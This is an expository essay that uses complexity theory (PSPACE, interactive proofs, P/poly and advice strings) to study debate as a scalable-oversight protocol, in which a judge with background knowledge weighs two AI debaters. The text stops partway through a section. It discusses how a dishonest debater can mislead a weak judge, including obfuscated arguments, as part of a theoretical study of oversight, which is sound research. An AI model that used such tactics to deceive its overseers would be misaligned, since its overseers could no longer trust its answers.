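# Nonuniform advice as a model of what a judge already knows

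## The judge in oversight and the basic complexity classes

AI oversight means checking what AI systems produce and rewarding or correcting the systems based on those checks. In every check, a judge, either a person or a model standing in for one, decides whether an answer is right. Judging becomes hard once systems take on work that their judges could not do themselves. Researchers on scalable oversight look for procedures that let a weak judge supervise a strong system, and some of them use tools from computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them.

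Suppose an AI system gives a judge, a research chemist who also plays chess, two answers to check. The first is that White can force a win from a certain chess position within forty moves. She knows the rules of chess but cannot confirm this, because the lines of play branch far faster than she can follow them. With unlimited time and paper, she could check it without learning any new facts. The second is that a certain catalyst yields mainly the left-handed form of a product, rather than its mirror image. Other chemists published this result years ago, but she never read it. An extra hour of thought would help her little, because she needs someone to tell her the result or has to run the experiment herself.

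Complexity theory is mainly about limits on time, so it is very useful for understanding the chess failure. It is much less clear whether it helps with the chemistry failure.

### Problems, time and memory

A decision problem is a yes-or-no question with infinitely many possible inputs. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard formalism, in which a problem is a set L of strings of zeros and ones, and x ∈ L means that the correct answer on input x is "yes". For example, a wedding host with a guest list and a list of pairs who have quarrelled might ask whether everyone can be seated at two tables so that no quarrelling pair shares one. Each wedding's two lists form one input, and the input length, n, is the number of bits it takes to write them down.

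A program runs in polynomial time if some fixed polynomial in n, such as n² or 5n³, bounds the number of steps it takes on every input of length n. Comparing each guest with every other guest takes polynomial time, about n² comparisons. Trying every subset of the guests takes exponential time, because there are 2ⁿ subsets. At n = 100, n³ is a million and 2ⁿ is more than 10³⁰, which is why theorists treat "polynomial" as a rough stand-in for "feasible". A program that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps is polynomial but impractical. Still, the definition is useful because it does not depend on the details of the machine.

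P is the class of decision problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. The two-table wedding is in P. The host seats any guest at table A. Everyone she has quarrelled with must go to table B, everyone they have quarrelled with must go to table A, and so on. If this puts two guests who have quarrelled at the same table, the answer is no. Otherwise, when no more seats are forced, the host starts again with a guest who has no seat yet. If everyone gets a seat this way, the answer is yes.

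NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can verify in polynomial time (Allender, Loui and Regan 2012). Formally, L is in NP if there is a polynomial-time program V such that x ∈ L exactly when some string w, of length polynomial in that of x, makes V(x, w) accept. The string w is called a witness. With a third table, the wedding becomes a problem of this kind. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for it, and fifty guests have 3⁵⁰ possible seating plans, more than 10²³. But a plan that works is a witness, and the host can check it against the list of quarrels in a few minutes. The definition guarantees short witnesses only for "yes" answers.

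PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in n. *Lecture 14*, a set of university course notes, describes it as what one could compute with feasible hardware and no time limit. For example, a program can determine whether the first player in a board game can force a win by checking every line of play, storing only the current line and reusing the space for the next. This takes exponential time but little memory, provided that the game ends after polynomially many moves.

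Ordinary chess has finitely many positions, so in principle a lookup table could hold the best move for each, as the course notes *CISC 462 — Lecture 21* point out. Complexity theorists therefore study games on n × n boards, where no single table suffices. Below, the amateur's chess problem means this n × n version, with a polynomial limit on the number of moves.

Every problem in P is in NP (the checker can ignore the witness and solve the problem itself), and every problem in NP is in PSPACE (a program can try all the witnesses one after another, reusing the same memory). Most theorists believe that the three classes differ, but nobody has proved even that P differs from PSPACE.

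### One expert whom the judge does not trust

A witness is a message from someone who may be lying, and it is safe to accept because the judge checks it. An interactive proof extends this to a conversation. A judge with limited time questions an expert of unlimited ability and then accepts or rejects the expert's claim. (The textbooks call them verifier and prover.)

Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, illustrate the idea with soft drinks. Marla claims she can taste the difference between Coke and Pepsi, and Arthur doubts her. He has her turn away while he puts the drinks in unmarked cups, tossing a coin to decide which goes on the left. She then tastes both and names them. They do this fifty times. If she cannot tell the drinks apart, she names all fifty pairs correctly with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, less than one in a quadrillion. Her success therefore convinces Arthur, even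 if he cannot taste the difference himself.

The formal definition asks for a judge who runs in polynomial time, may toss coins, and meets two conditions:

- Completeness: if the claim is true, some expert makes the judge accept with probability at least 2/3.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, every expert, whatever its strategy, makes the judge accept with probability at most 1/3.

The exact fractions hardly matter, because the judge can make the error as small as she likes by repeating the conversation and taking the majority verdict. Arora and Barak show that a judge who tosses no coins gains nothing from the conversation beyond NP, because the expert can predict all her questions and write out the whole exchange in advance as an ordinary witness.

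When the judge can flip coins, IP, the class of problems that have interactive proofs, becomes much larger. For any fixed judge, a program with polynomial memory can compute the best expert strategy, so IP cannot exceed PSPACE. More surprisingly, IP contains all of PSPACE. Adi Shamir completed the proof that the two classes are equal, building on a technique of Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan. So our chess amateur could, in theory, question a single untrusted grandmaster and become nearly certain whether White has a forced win, even on an enormous board.

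### Two experts who disagree

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) applied this style of reasoning to AI oversight, with a second expert in place of the coins. In its zero-sum debate game, two AI agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. The design relies on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

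To see what such a game could achieve at best, Irving and colleagues replace the human with an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm H, which reads the question and the statements and outputs one bit. They place no limit on the debaters' computing power. Suppose Alice argues for "yes" on a yes-or-no question q, and Bob argues for "no". Alice has a winning strategy in a two-statement debate exactly when there exists a statement x such that for all replies y, H(q, x, y) = 1. Each further statement adds another "there exists" (written ∃) or "for all" (∀) to the formula, and the class of problems that debate can decide grows.

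| Statements in the debate | Alice wins if | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) = 1 | P |
| 1 | ∃x: H(q, x) = 1 | NP |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1 | Σ₂P |
| polynomially many | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ …: H(q, x₀, x₁, …) = 1 | PSPACE |

Σ₂P is the second level of a sequence of classes called the polynomial hierarchy, and a debate with any fixed number of statements corresponds to some level of it. The last row is their theorem that for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge such that optimal play, in a debate of polynomially many statements, gives the right answer.

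The proof is two lines long because it relies on the textbook fact that every PSPACE problem has a formula of this alternating kind. To see why this is true, suppose a program with m bits of memory decides the problem. It has roughly 2ᵐ possible memory states and cannot revisit one without looping forever, so its run lasts at most about 2ᵐ steps. Alice claims that the run ends in "yes". The run is too long to show to the judge, so she states only what the memory holds at the halfway point. Bob then picks the half he disputes. Alice states the memory at the midpoint of that half, Bob chooses again, and after about m rounds they are arguing over a single step, which the judge checks against the program's rules.

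If Alice's original claim is false, then whatever midpoint she gives, at least one half is false too, and Bob can pick it. If her claim is true, she gives true midpoints and Bob never finds a false half. Written with quantifiers, her claim is that there exists a midpoint such that for both halves there exists a midpoint, and so on down.

Irving and colleagues give a version of this for counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to split her total between the two halves of the range, and claims four primes in 1–8 and three in 9–16. The four is right, so Bob disputes the three. Alice splits it into one in 9–12 and two in 13–16, and Bob disputes the two. She splits that into one in 13–14 and one in 15–16. Bob disputes the second, so Alice must name a prime in 15–16. She names 15, the judge notices that 15 is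 3 × 5, and Bob wins. The judge has done a few additions and tested one number. For numbers of n bits there are 2ⁿ candidates to count, but the debate needs only about n rounds.

Debate of this kind cannot go beyond PSPACE, because a program can explore the tree of all possible debates in polynomial space, as it can with the board game. The idea is older than AI oversight. Li and colleagues trace it to work on alternating Turing machines that Chandra and co-authors published in 1981. The judge contributes surprisingly little, since adding a second, opposed expert is enough to extend what a judge who tosses no coins can decide from NP to all of PSPACE.

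### What the analogy leaves out

Irving and colleagues describe these complexity arguments as "analogies only" and do not expect trainable systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They conclude that, in principle, the only limits could be the strength of the models and the ability to train them, with the judge's supervision adding none. They also list what the theory omits, noting that it assumes judges who are "limited but free of error" and debaters with unlimited power.

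Theorists have worked mostly on the debaters' computational power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) explains that a dishonest debater can sometimes produce, in polynomial time, an argument that an honest opponent would need exponential time to refute. This is known as the obfuscated argument problem. Later protocols therefore restrict both debaters to feasible computation. Li and colleagues also change the model of the judge. They represent human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions of a set kind in one step, and count how often a protocol has to consult it.

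None of this bears directly on the chemist, because in the 2018 model H is a uniform program, meaning one finite text that handles inputs of every length. That text can contain facts. Writing ten thousand reactions and their outcomes into H would let it correctly answer ten thousand questions that it previously got wrong. But a decision problem has infinitely many inputs, and changing the answers to finitely many of them never moves a problem into or out of P. Judges with and without a chemistry degree therefore count as equally powerful. The theory includes the time each judge has per question, but not what the better-educated judge knows.

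This matters because debate treats the two failures very differently. It is close to ideal for the chess failure, because two strong debaters play the position out and the amateur only has to check that the moves are legal and see who won. Irving and colleagues make the same observation about Go, where an amateur can often tell which of two professionals is stronger by watching one game, without being able to evaluate the moves.

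Suppose the two debaters disagree about whether the catalyst's product is left-handed or right-handed, and each describes an experiment. However far they narrow the dispute, it ends at a laboratory result that the judge has never seen. Irving and colleagues concede the general point, noting that a debate about whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin.

Their own experiment avoids this difficulty. They could not build agents that reason better than people, so they gave the agents information that the judge lacked. The agents saw an image of a handwritten digit, and the judge, a small image classifier, saw only the pixels that they revealed. Given six random pixels, the judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest agent and a liar committed to their answers and took turns choosing the six pixels, the honest agent won 88.9% of the time. That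 is a large gain for a judge who lacks information, but the rules did not let either agent misreport a pixel. The judge could be misled only by the choice of pixels, whereas the chemist can also be given false facts.

A mathematical example from the same paper looks more encouraging. The debaters dispute a step in a proof about category theory, which the judge has never studied. If both accept that forgetful functors are unique, that left adjoints are unique, and that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, she can conclude that the free functor is unique without knowing what any of these words mean, because the inference is valid by its form. Her ignorance would matter if the debaters disagreed about a premise. In mathematics they could then turn to a proof of that premise, and eventually to axioms, but this may not be possible for the catalyst.

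The chemist's difficulty may be the same as the chess player's, a computation too long to carry out. Irving and colleagues also list the simulation of a physical process among the problems in PSPACE, provided that its state fits in polynomial memory. If the outcome of the reaction follows from laws that the chemist knows and a starting state that she can write down, two debaters could in principle settle a dispute about it by repeatedly halving the simulation, as they do with a program's run. Irving and colleagues warn that this works only for deterministic simulation, since a dishonest debater could otherwise choose the random noise to suit itself. Conversely, the lookup table for ordinary chess suggests that the right stored knowledge would make the chess player's search unnecessary.

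So the difference between the two failures is not simply the difference between chess and chemistry. To define it formally, the model needs a judge whose knowledge can grow with the length of the questions while her time per question stays polynomial. Complexity theory represents such knowledge as an advice string, an extra input that is the same for all questions of a given length. Advice has begun to appear in the debate literature. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) states its main theorem for PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with advice of polynomial length.

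## Advice strings and the class P/poly

An advice string can depend only on the question's length. All 500-bit questions come with the same string, which can differ from the one for 501-bit questions. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton introduced advice strings in a 1980 conference paper, whose final version was *Turing machines that take advice* (1982). They were trying to make progress on the P versus NP problem. The lecture notes *Circuits and Karp-Lipton* (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2016) explain that proving NP problems stay hard even for programs with polynomial-length advice would also prove P ≠ NP.

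### What the definition requires

Fix a function f that limits the length of the advice, such as f(n) = n². A decision problem L is in the class P/f(n) if there exist

- a program M that runs in polynomial time, and
- an infinite sequence of strings a₀, a₁, a₂, …, where aₙ has at most f(n) bits,

such that for every length n and every question x of length n, M(x, aₙ) accepts exactly when x ∈ L. P/poly is the class of problems for which some polynomial f is enough.

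We choose M first, then a string aₙ for each length n, and only then the question x. The string therefore has to work for all 2ⁿ questions of length n. If it could depend on x, one bit would be enough to solve any decision problem, because that bit could be the answer.

An NP witness comes from someone who has seen the question, and the program must check it. The writer of an advice string has not seen the question, but M can take the string as correct. Scott Aaronson makes fun of this arrangement in *The Karp-Lipton Advice Column*, on his blog Shtetl-Optimized. His advice columnist, "poly", is infinitely wise and benevolent but learns only how many characters each letter has, so everyone who writes 221 characters gets the same reply. When a commenter asked whether she should also prove her claims, Aaronson replied that her advice is so trustworthy that a proof would be superfluous. Advice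 in P/poly is trusted by definition, so the class does not cover advice from an expert who might lie.

Tutorial notes from the University of Toronto (2013) describe a programmer who expects inputs of a certain kind and builds some "tacit knowledge" about them into the program. The programmer could sort inputs into any categories, but theorists make advice depend on length because the inputs to every problem have one. For the chemist of the previous section, advice is like a handbook on her shelf. Its publisher knew roughly what sort of question she would face, but not that she would be asked about this catalyst.

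The judge can use a single handbook for all questions of up to n bits, made by joining a₀, a₁, …, aₙ. If the length of each aᵢ is polynomial in i, the length of the handbook is polynomial in n. The handbook may grow as the questions get longer, whereas the text of a uniform program is fixed.

The advice string's length must be capped well below 2ⁿ bits. There are 2ⁿ questions of length n, so a string of 2ⁿ bits could list every answer, and a judge who could look up the right entry directly would need no reasoning.

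### The same class in terms of circuits

A Boolean circuit is a wiring diagram with n inputs, one for each bit of the question. Each gate computes the AND or the OR of two earlier bits, or the NOT of one, and the last gate gives the answer. The size of the circuit is the total number of inputs and gates.

A circuit takes questions of only one length, so a decision problem needs a family of circuits C₁, C₂, C₃, …, one for each length. The circuits need not be related to one another. Bun (2023), in *Karp-Lipton, Circuit Lower Bounds, Restricted Circuit Classes*, calls this the key conceptual difference between circuits and ordinary programs, which use the same algorithm at every length.

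A problem is in P/poly exactly when a family of polynomial-size circuits decides it.

Suppose first that the problem has small circuits. Let the advice aₙ be a description of Cₙ that lists each gate's type and the two nodes that feed it. For a circuit with 10,000 nodes, two node numbers take 28 bits and the type takes 2, so the description has about 300,000 bits. The program M reads the description, evaluates the gates in order, and outputs the last value, all in polynomial time.

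The same M works for every problem in P/poly, since it just evaluates the circuit it receives. Only the advice changes from one problem to another. Advice can therefore be a method as well as a list of facts, and it may give a judge a skill that she could not have worked out for herself.

For the other direction, suppose that M decides the problem with advice aₙ and takes T steps. We can record the run in a grid whose row t shows M's memory after t steps, one cell per symbol. The cell M is working on also records M's internal state. M can move by at most one cell per step, so the content of any cell depends only on the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. A circuit of fixed size can compute a cell from those three, and the same circuit works everywhere in the grid. About T² copies of it, wired together, reproduce the whole run.

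This large circuit takes the bits of x and the bits of aₙ as inputs. Since aₙ is the same for every question of length n, the builder can set its bits permanently, which theorists call hardwiring. The remaining circuit takes only x and has size about T², which is polynomial in n. Lecture notes from the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) give similar bounds for both directions: a program can simulate a circuit of size s in about s² steps, and a program that takes t steps on its question and advice together yields a circuit of size about t².

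The circuit version also shows how P/poly differs from P. If a single program could write out Cₙ in time polynomial in n, a uniform judge could build the circuit herself and run it, and the problem would be in P. P/poly only requires that small circuits exist, even if nobody can find them.

Arora and Barak point out that a small circuit might solve every instance of some hard NP problem with up to 100,000 variables. A government could then pay for something like the Manhattan Project to find the circuit and put it on a chip. Karp and Lipton proved that if all NP problems had polynomial-size circuits, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level, which most theorists think does not happen.

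### A bit that no program can compute

The halting problem is to decide whether a given program eventually stops on a given input. No program can do this correctly in every case, however long it runs. *A Note on the Non-Uniform Model of Computation*, an MIT course handout, uses a version of the problem to show how odd P/poly is.

We can number all the pairs of a program and an input as 1, 2, 3, and so on, and write the question of whether pair n halts as a string of n ones. Each length then has only one meaningful question, and one bit of advice, aₙ, is enough to answer it. This bit is 1 if pair n halts and 0 if it does not. M outputs aₙ if the string it receives consists entirely of ones, and rejects otherwise.

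So this problem, the unary halting problem, is solvable in polynomial time with one bit of advice per input length. Without advice it is unsolvable, because a program that solved it would also let us solve the ordinary halting problem. Given a program and an input, we would find the number of the pair, write out that many ones, and run that program on them. This might take exponential time, but the halting problem is unsolvable even with unlimited time.

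This is consistent with the definition, which requires only that the right strings exist. For each n, one of the two possible bits is correct, even if nobody will ever find out which. Any infinite sequence of bits can serve as advice, and different sequences give different problems. P/poly therefore contains uncountably many problems (Computational Complexity blog, 2005), whereas there are only countably many programs.

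The unary problem is an extreme case, because M only copies a bit. The judge has far more computing to do if questions name pairs in the usual compact way, so that there are up to 2ⁿ of them at length n. Let the advice be the number of n-bit questions whose answer is "yes", which takes n + 1 bits to write. A judge with unlimited time can run all 2ⁿ computations in parallel until that many have stopped, and she then knows that the others never will. For 100-bit questions, 101 bits of advice would settle about 10³⁰ halting questions. But a judge with limited time can't extract these answers from the advice, because there is no limit on how long she might have to wait. This method therefore does not put the ordinary halting problem in P/poly.

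### Random coin tosses as advice

The next kind of advice contains no facts. BPP is the class of decision problems that a polynomial-time program can solve by tossing coins, answering each question correctly with probability at least 2/3. BPP lies inside P/poly. Leonard Adleman proved this in 1978 for programs that can err on only one of the two answers, and Charles Bennett and John Gill extended it to all of BPP in 1981.

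A sequence of coin tosses can serve as the advice only if it works for every question of length n. The program's guarantee implies that some sequence works for two thirds of these questions, but that sequence may fail on the rest.

We can reduce the error by running the program 18n times with fresh coin tosses and taking the majority verdict. A standard bound on sums of independent trials shows that, on any given question of length n, the majority is wrong with probability at most e⁻ⁿ. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their probabilities. There are 2ⁿ questions of length n, so a random sequence of tosses fails on at least one of them with probability at most 2ⁿ × e⁻ⁿ = (2/e)ⁿ, which is less than 1. Some sequence must therefore be right on every question, and that sequence serves as the advice. Its length is polynomial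 because it contains the tosses for 18n runs of a polynomial-time program.

For 100-bit questions, (2/e)¹⁰⁰ is less than one in twenty trillion, so nearly every sequence works, and a judge could get good advice by tossing coins once and keeping the result. This advice saves her from tossing coins but, unlike the chemist's handbook, gives her no knowledge. That is a reason not to read "in P/poly" as "solvable by someone with the right background knowledge". Most theorists believe that BPP = P anyway, in which case coin tosses never gave any extra power.

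Primality testing is a good practical example. The Miller–Rabin test checks an odd number N using a second number a, called the base. Let N − 1 = 2ˢd, where d is odd. If N is prime and does not divide a, then either aᵈ leaves remainder 1 when divided by N, or one of aᵈ, a²ᵈ, a⁴ᵈ, …, up to the exponent 2ˢ⁻¹d, leaves remainder N − 1. If N does not divide a and neither happens, N must be composite.

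Some composites pass for some bases. For example, 2047 = 23 × 89 passes with base 2, because 2¹¹ = 2048 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 2047, and here d = 1023 is a multiple of 11. It fails with base 3. Michael Rabin proved that a composite N passes for at most a quarter of the bases between 1 and N − 1, as *Strengthening the Baillie-PSW primality test* (2020) restates.

A single fixed list of 33 bases can work for every 64-bit number. Suppose we choose the bases at random, from a range much larger than 2⁶⁴ so that the same list can serve every N. A given 64-bit composite passes all 33 with probability at most 4⁻³³ = 2⁻⁶⁶. There are fewer than 2⁶⁴ such composites, so the probability that any of them passes all 33 is at most 2⁶⁴ × 2⁻⁶⁶ = 1/4. At least three quarters of all such lists therefore work for every 64-bit number. The list fits in a few lines, while a table of answers for all 64-bit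 numbers would take more than two million terabytes.

Number theorists have found much shorter lists, by locating the composites that get past a given set of bases.

| Fixed list of bases | What it covers |
|---|---|
| the 11 primes from 2 to 31 | all numbers below about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ |
| the 12 primes from 2 to 37 | all numbers below about 3.2 × 10²³ |
| the 13 primes from 2 to 41 | all numbers below about 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
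| 2, 325, 9375, 28178, 450775, 9780504, 1795265022 | all 64-bit numbers |

Eleven primes are not quite enough for 64-bit numbers, which go up to about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, because the composite 3,825,123,056,546,413,051 passes all eleven. Jiang and Deng (2012), in *Strong pseudoprimes to the first 9 prime bases*, credit this composite to Zhang. Twelve primes are enough, because Sorenson and Webster (2015), in *Strong Pseudoprimes to Twelve Prime Bases*, found by computer search that the smallest composite to pass all twelve has 24 digits. The list of seven comes from Jim Sinclair, and *Problem* (2026), a programming note on the 32-bit case, reproduces it.

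*Improving MATLAB's isprime performance without arbitrary-precision arithmetic* (2021) applies this idea in a replacement for MATLAB's built-in prime test. The replacement uses a fixed list of bases and cuts the time to test a 64-bit number from about 30 seconds to about 0.1.

Each list works only up to some length. The 24-digit composite takes 79 bits to write down, so the twelve primes that are perfect at 64 bits give a wrong answer at 79. Arnault (1995), in *Rabin-Miller primality test*, constructed composites that pass for all the bases that an algebra program called ScratchPad used. The union bound guarantees that a good list exists at every length, with the number of bases growing roughly in proportion to the length, but somebody has to supply a new one as the numbers grow. (Primality no longer strictly needs advice, since mathematicians found a polynomial-time test without coin tosses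 in 2002.)

Combining advice with coin tosses raises a problem of definition. Under Karp and Lipton's definition, a language L is in a class C with advice if there is a problem A in C such that x ∈ L exactly when the pair (x, aₙ) is in A, where aₙ is the advice string. If C is BPP, the program for A must keep its error below 1/3 even when the advice is wrong. Lance Fortnow explains in *Definitions of Advice* (2006) that this gives classes that do not match their natural interpretation, and that papers often state that they require this error bound only when the advice is correct.

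A definition of BPP with advice can require the bound on error probability to hold for all advice or only for correct advice. With polynomial advice, the class equals P/poly either way. For a judge who questions an expert, soundness is also a promise about the probability of error, so any definition of such a judge has to settle whether the promise must hold when her advice is wrong.

### How much advice most problems need

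There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible 20-bit questions. A yes/no function assigns one of two answers to each, so there are 2^1,048,576 such functions.

Suppose the program M is fixed and receives an advice string of length a. Each string makes M compute one function on the 20-bit questions, so M can compute at most 2ᵃ functions. There are 1,048,576 questions. A million bits of advice is 48,576 bits fewer than that, so it can select at most one in 2^48,576 of all the functions. For nearly all functions, the judge needs about as many bits of advice as a complete list of answers would contain.

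A better program would not help much, because the text of M is also a string of bits, and programs of p bits with a bits of advice can compute at most 2^(p+a) functions in total. More time would not help either, because this bound holds however long M runs, even for a judge who can think for a billion years. Most limits in complexity theory, by contrast, come from time or memory.

The same count gives a decision problem outside P/poly. All programs can be listed in order. For each large n, the first n programs, each run with every advice string of up to n^(log n) bits, compute at most n × 2^(n^(log n) + 1) functions on n-bit questions. This is far fewer than the 2^(2ⁿ) that exist, so we can choose one that they all miss and let it define the answers at length n. Every program is among the first n once n is large enough, and n^(log n) eventually exceeds any polynomial, so no program with polynomial-length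 advice can be right at every length, even with unlimited time.

Claude Shannon gave the circuit version in 1949, and Arora and Barak present it as a short counting argument. In a circuit with s nodes, each gate has one of three types and takes its inputs from at most s² pairs of nodes, so there are at most 3s² ≤ s³ choices per gate and s³ˢ circuits in all. If s = 2ⁿ/(10n), the number of circuits is below 2^(0.3 × 2ⁿ), a vanishing fraction of the 2^(2ⁿ) functions on n-bit inputs. For 20-bit questions, almost every function needs a circuit with more than 5,200 nodes.

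Shannon showed that most functions of n bits need roughly 2ⁿ/n gates, and Oleg Lupanov showed in 1965 that no function needs many more (Sabharwal 2004, notes on a lecture by Paul Beame). *Reviewing Bounds on the Circuit Size of the Hardest Functions* (Frandsen and Miltersen 2005) gives the size of the hardest function to within a factor that approaches 1 as n grows. Counting gates agrees with counting bits of advice, because it takes on the order of n bits to specify where a gate gets its inputs, so 2ⁿ/n gates take about 2ⁿ bits to describe.

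The argument is about most functions, and most functions have no pattern. The outcomes of chemical reactions do have patterns, and a few rules may cover thousands of cases, so the argument does not show that the chemist needs an impossibly large handbook. It also does not identify any particular natural problem as hard. Arora and Barak reported in 2007 that, after two decades of work, the best lower bound for any problem in NP was only 5n gates.

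Whether a million bits is a lot also depends on how long the questions are. Suppose each question to the chemist is 1,024 bits long, where the first 20 bits identify a reaction and the rest are details that do not affect the answer. She needs one bit for each of the 1,048,576 reactions, which is exactly 1,024² bits. In general, the first 2 log₂ n bits of an n-bit question can identify one of n² reactions, so she can answer every question with a handbook of n² bits, and the problem is in P/poly. (Arora and Barak use a similar trick, applying a hard function to the first few bits of a long input, to prove that larger circuits can decide strictly more problems.) If the reactions follow no pattern, the counting argument applies to the 20 bits that matter, so no handbook much shorter than n² bits would be enough, however long she thought about each question.

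## A debate judge who holds advice

In the formal model of a debate judge with advice, the judge's running time stands for the reasoning she can do about one question. The advice string stands for her background knowledge, which she has before she sees the question and can use on many others. The input length stands for the size of the question. For the chemist, the running time is an afternoon's work on the catalyst, the advice string is the handbook on her shelf, and the input length is the number of bits it takes to describe the reaction and its conditions.

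This mapping is an interpretation. Karp and Lipton were studying P and NP, and no theorem connects an advice string with anything a person knows. The University of Toronto notes come closest to making this connection, since they describe a programmer who may build in statistics about the expected inputs, or something encoded "on a hunch". Unlike advice in P/poly, however, a hunch can be wrong. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists ten open problems about debate protocols. One concerns systematic human error, but none concerns what the judge knows beforehand.

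### What might count as the string

Professional training is the obvious candidate for the judge's advice. The chemist acquired it before the question arrived, it helps her with thousands of reactions, and nobody chose it with this catalyst in mind. But nobody can write it out, so the debaters have to guess what she knows.

A written guideline avoids that problem, because both debaters can read it. The judge in Irving and colleagues' proposal already follows instructions such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." However, an instruction that is the same for questions of every length is part of the judge's program rather than advice. A guideline counts as advice only if longer questions may come with longer guidelines, as when the manual for reviewing a drug application is longer than the manual for checking a prescription.

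The weights of a judge model, the numbers that training adjusts, fit the definition of advice best. Irving and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict human verdicts could judge most debates, to save human time. A neural network with a fixed input length is in effect a circuit. Its weights describe the circuit, and M is the program that runs any such network given its weights. Eight billion 16-bit weights make an advice string of 128 billion bits, or 16 gigabytes.

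Weights also show where the mapping blurs. It assigns reasoning to the running time and knowledge to the string, but a model's weights contain the boiling point of benzene along with the habit of checking units. A chemist's training is mixed in the same way. So "background knowledge" in this model has to include skills. (One can also object that people and models have a fixed size, so none of these strings grows as the questions get longer.)

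### Debate with public advice

We assume that both debaters can read the judge's handbook. If they couldn't, they would not know which arguments win, and the proof below would fail.

For each length n, the judge H holds a fixed string aₙ of polynomial length. Alice and Bob debate an n-bit question x as before, in statements of polynomial total length, but H now reads aₙ along with x and the debate. This debate decides a problem L if Alice can force a win whenever x ∈ L, and Bob can force a win whenever x ∉ L.

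Debates of this kind can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. To prove this, we treat the advice as part of the question and use the theorem that debate without advice decides exactly PSPACE. Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* states both directions of that theorem.

Suppose first that L is in PSPACE/poly. Then some program M with polynomial memory accepts the pair (x, aₙ) exactly when x ∈ L. Let A be the problem of deciding whether M accepts a given pair (x, a). A is an ordinary PSPACE problem, because the advice is now part of the input, so A has a debate with a polynomial-time judge. When the judge of L receives x, she looks up aₙ and asks the debaters to argue about whether (x, aₙ) is in A. The pair is only polynomially longer than x, so the debate's length and the judge's running time stay polynomial in n.

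For the other direction, suppose that a judge H with advice aₙ decides L by debate. Let B be the set of pairs (x, a) for which Alice can force a win when the judge holds the string a. As with debate without advice, a program can decide B in polynomial memory, so B is in PSPACE. Since x ∈ L exactly when (x, aₙ) ∈ B, L is in PSPACE/poly.

This second argument works for every string a, including strings full of errors, because one of the two players can always force a win in a game with a fixed length, no hidden moves and no draws. A judge who tosses coins can lose her error guarantee when her advice is wrong, which is why BPP with advice needed a careful definition. A debate judge with wrong advice still gives a definite verdict, but the honest debater may lose.

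The theorem lets us combine the chess failure and the chemistry failure in one example. Suppose a reactor passes through a million stages, and each stage follows from the previous one by a rule that the chemist could not have worked out but that the handbook lists. With only the handbook, she can look up any rule but has no time to apply a million. With only the debaters, she can narrow a dispute about the final state to a single stage by halving the range of stages about twenty times, but she cannot tell who is right about that stage. With both, she can look up the rule for that stage and settle the dispute.

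Public advice adds power, since the unary halting problem is in PSPACE/poly but not in PSPACE. The counting argument still applies, because once we fix H, advice strings of *a* bits can select at most 2ᵃ functions, no matter how skilled the debaters are.

### Counting the bits that the judge reads

Brown-Cohen and colleagues reach the same class by asking how much of a debate the judge has to read. They fix a yes/no function f on n-bit questions. The debaters write their bits in turn, and the judge then reads individual bits of the question and the debate, choosing each position based on the bits she has already read. The Debate Query Complexity of f, written DQC(f), is the smallest worst-case number of reads among debates in which the honest debater can force the right verdict.

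This measure does not limit the length of the debate, the power of the debaters, or the judge's thinking time between reads. (One sentence of the definition has the debaters ignorant of the question, but a later remark has both of them seeing it, and the proofs need them to see it.)

A simple counting argument gives a lower bound on the number of reads the judge needs. Her first read is always at the same position. Her second can be at either of two positions, depending on the first bit, her third at any of four, and so on. A judge who makes ℓ reads can therefore reach at most 2^ℓ − 1 positions over all possible runs. If the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit question, she must be able to reach all n positions, so ℓ must be more than log₂ n. For a million bits, that is at least 20 reads.

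An example for the upper bound is a debate over whether a 1,048,576-bit question contains an odd number of ones. Alice says that it does, and she writes down after each bit whether the count so far is odd or even. Bob then names one position in her record, which takes 20 bits. The judge reads those 20 bits, Alice's entry at that position, her previous entry, and the matching bit of the question, for a total of 23 bits. Bob wins if Alice's entry does not follow from the other two bits, or if he names the last position and her entry there is "even". Otherwise Alice wins.

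If the count is odd, Alice writes a true record and Bob has no false step to name. If the count is even, any record that ends in "odd" contains at least one false step, and Bob names it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this cross-examination, and it works for any function with a known circuit. Alice writes the value of every gate, and Bob names one whose value does not follow from its two inputs. The judge reads log₂(size) bits to learn which gate Bob named, then three more bits for the gate's value and its two inputs. So DQC(f) ≤ log₂(size) + 3, where size is the number of gates in a circuit for f.

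They also give a method that depends on the circuit's depth, which is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output. At an OR gate that Alice claims is 1, she points to an input that she says is 1. At an AND gate that she claims is 1, both inputs would have to be 1, so Bob points to one that he says is 0. They continue down the circuit until they reach a bit of the question, which the judge reads. This takes at most depth + 1 reads. The method works well for shallow circuits, but a circuit with a million gates and a depth of 1,000 would need up to 1,001 reads, while cross-examination needs 23.

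### The theorem and its lookup table

By the main theorem, PSPACE/poly is exactly the class of problems whose DQC is at most a constant times log n.

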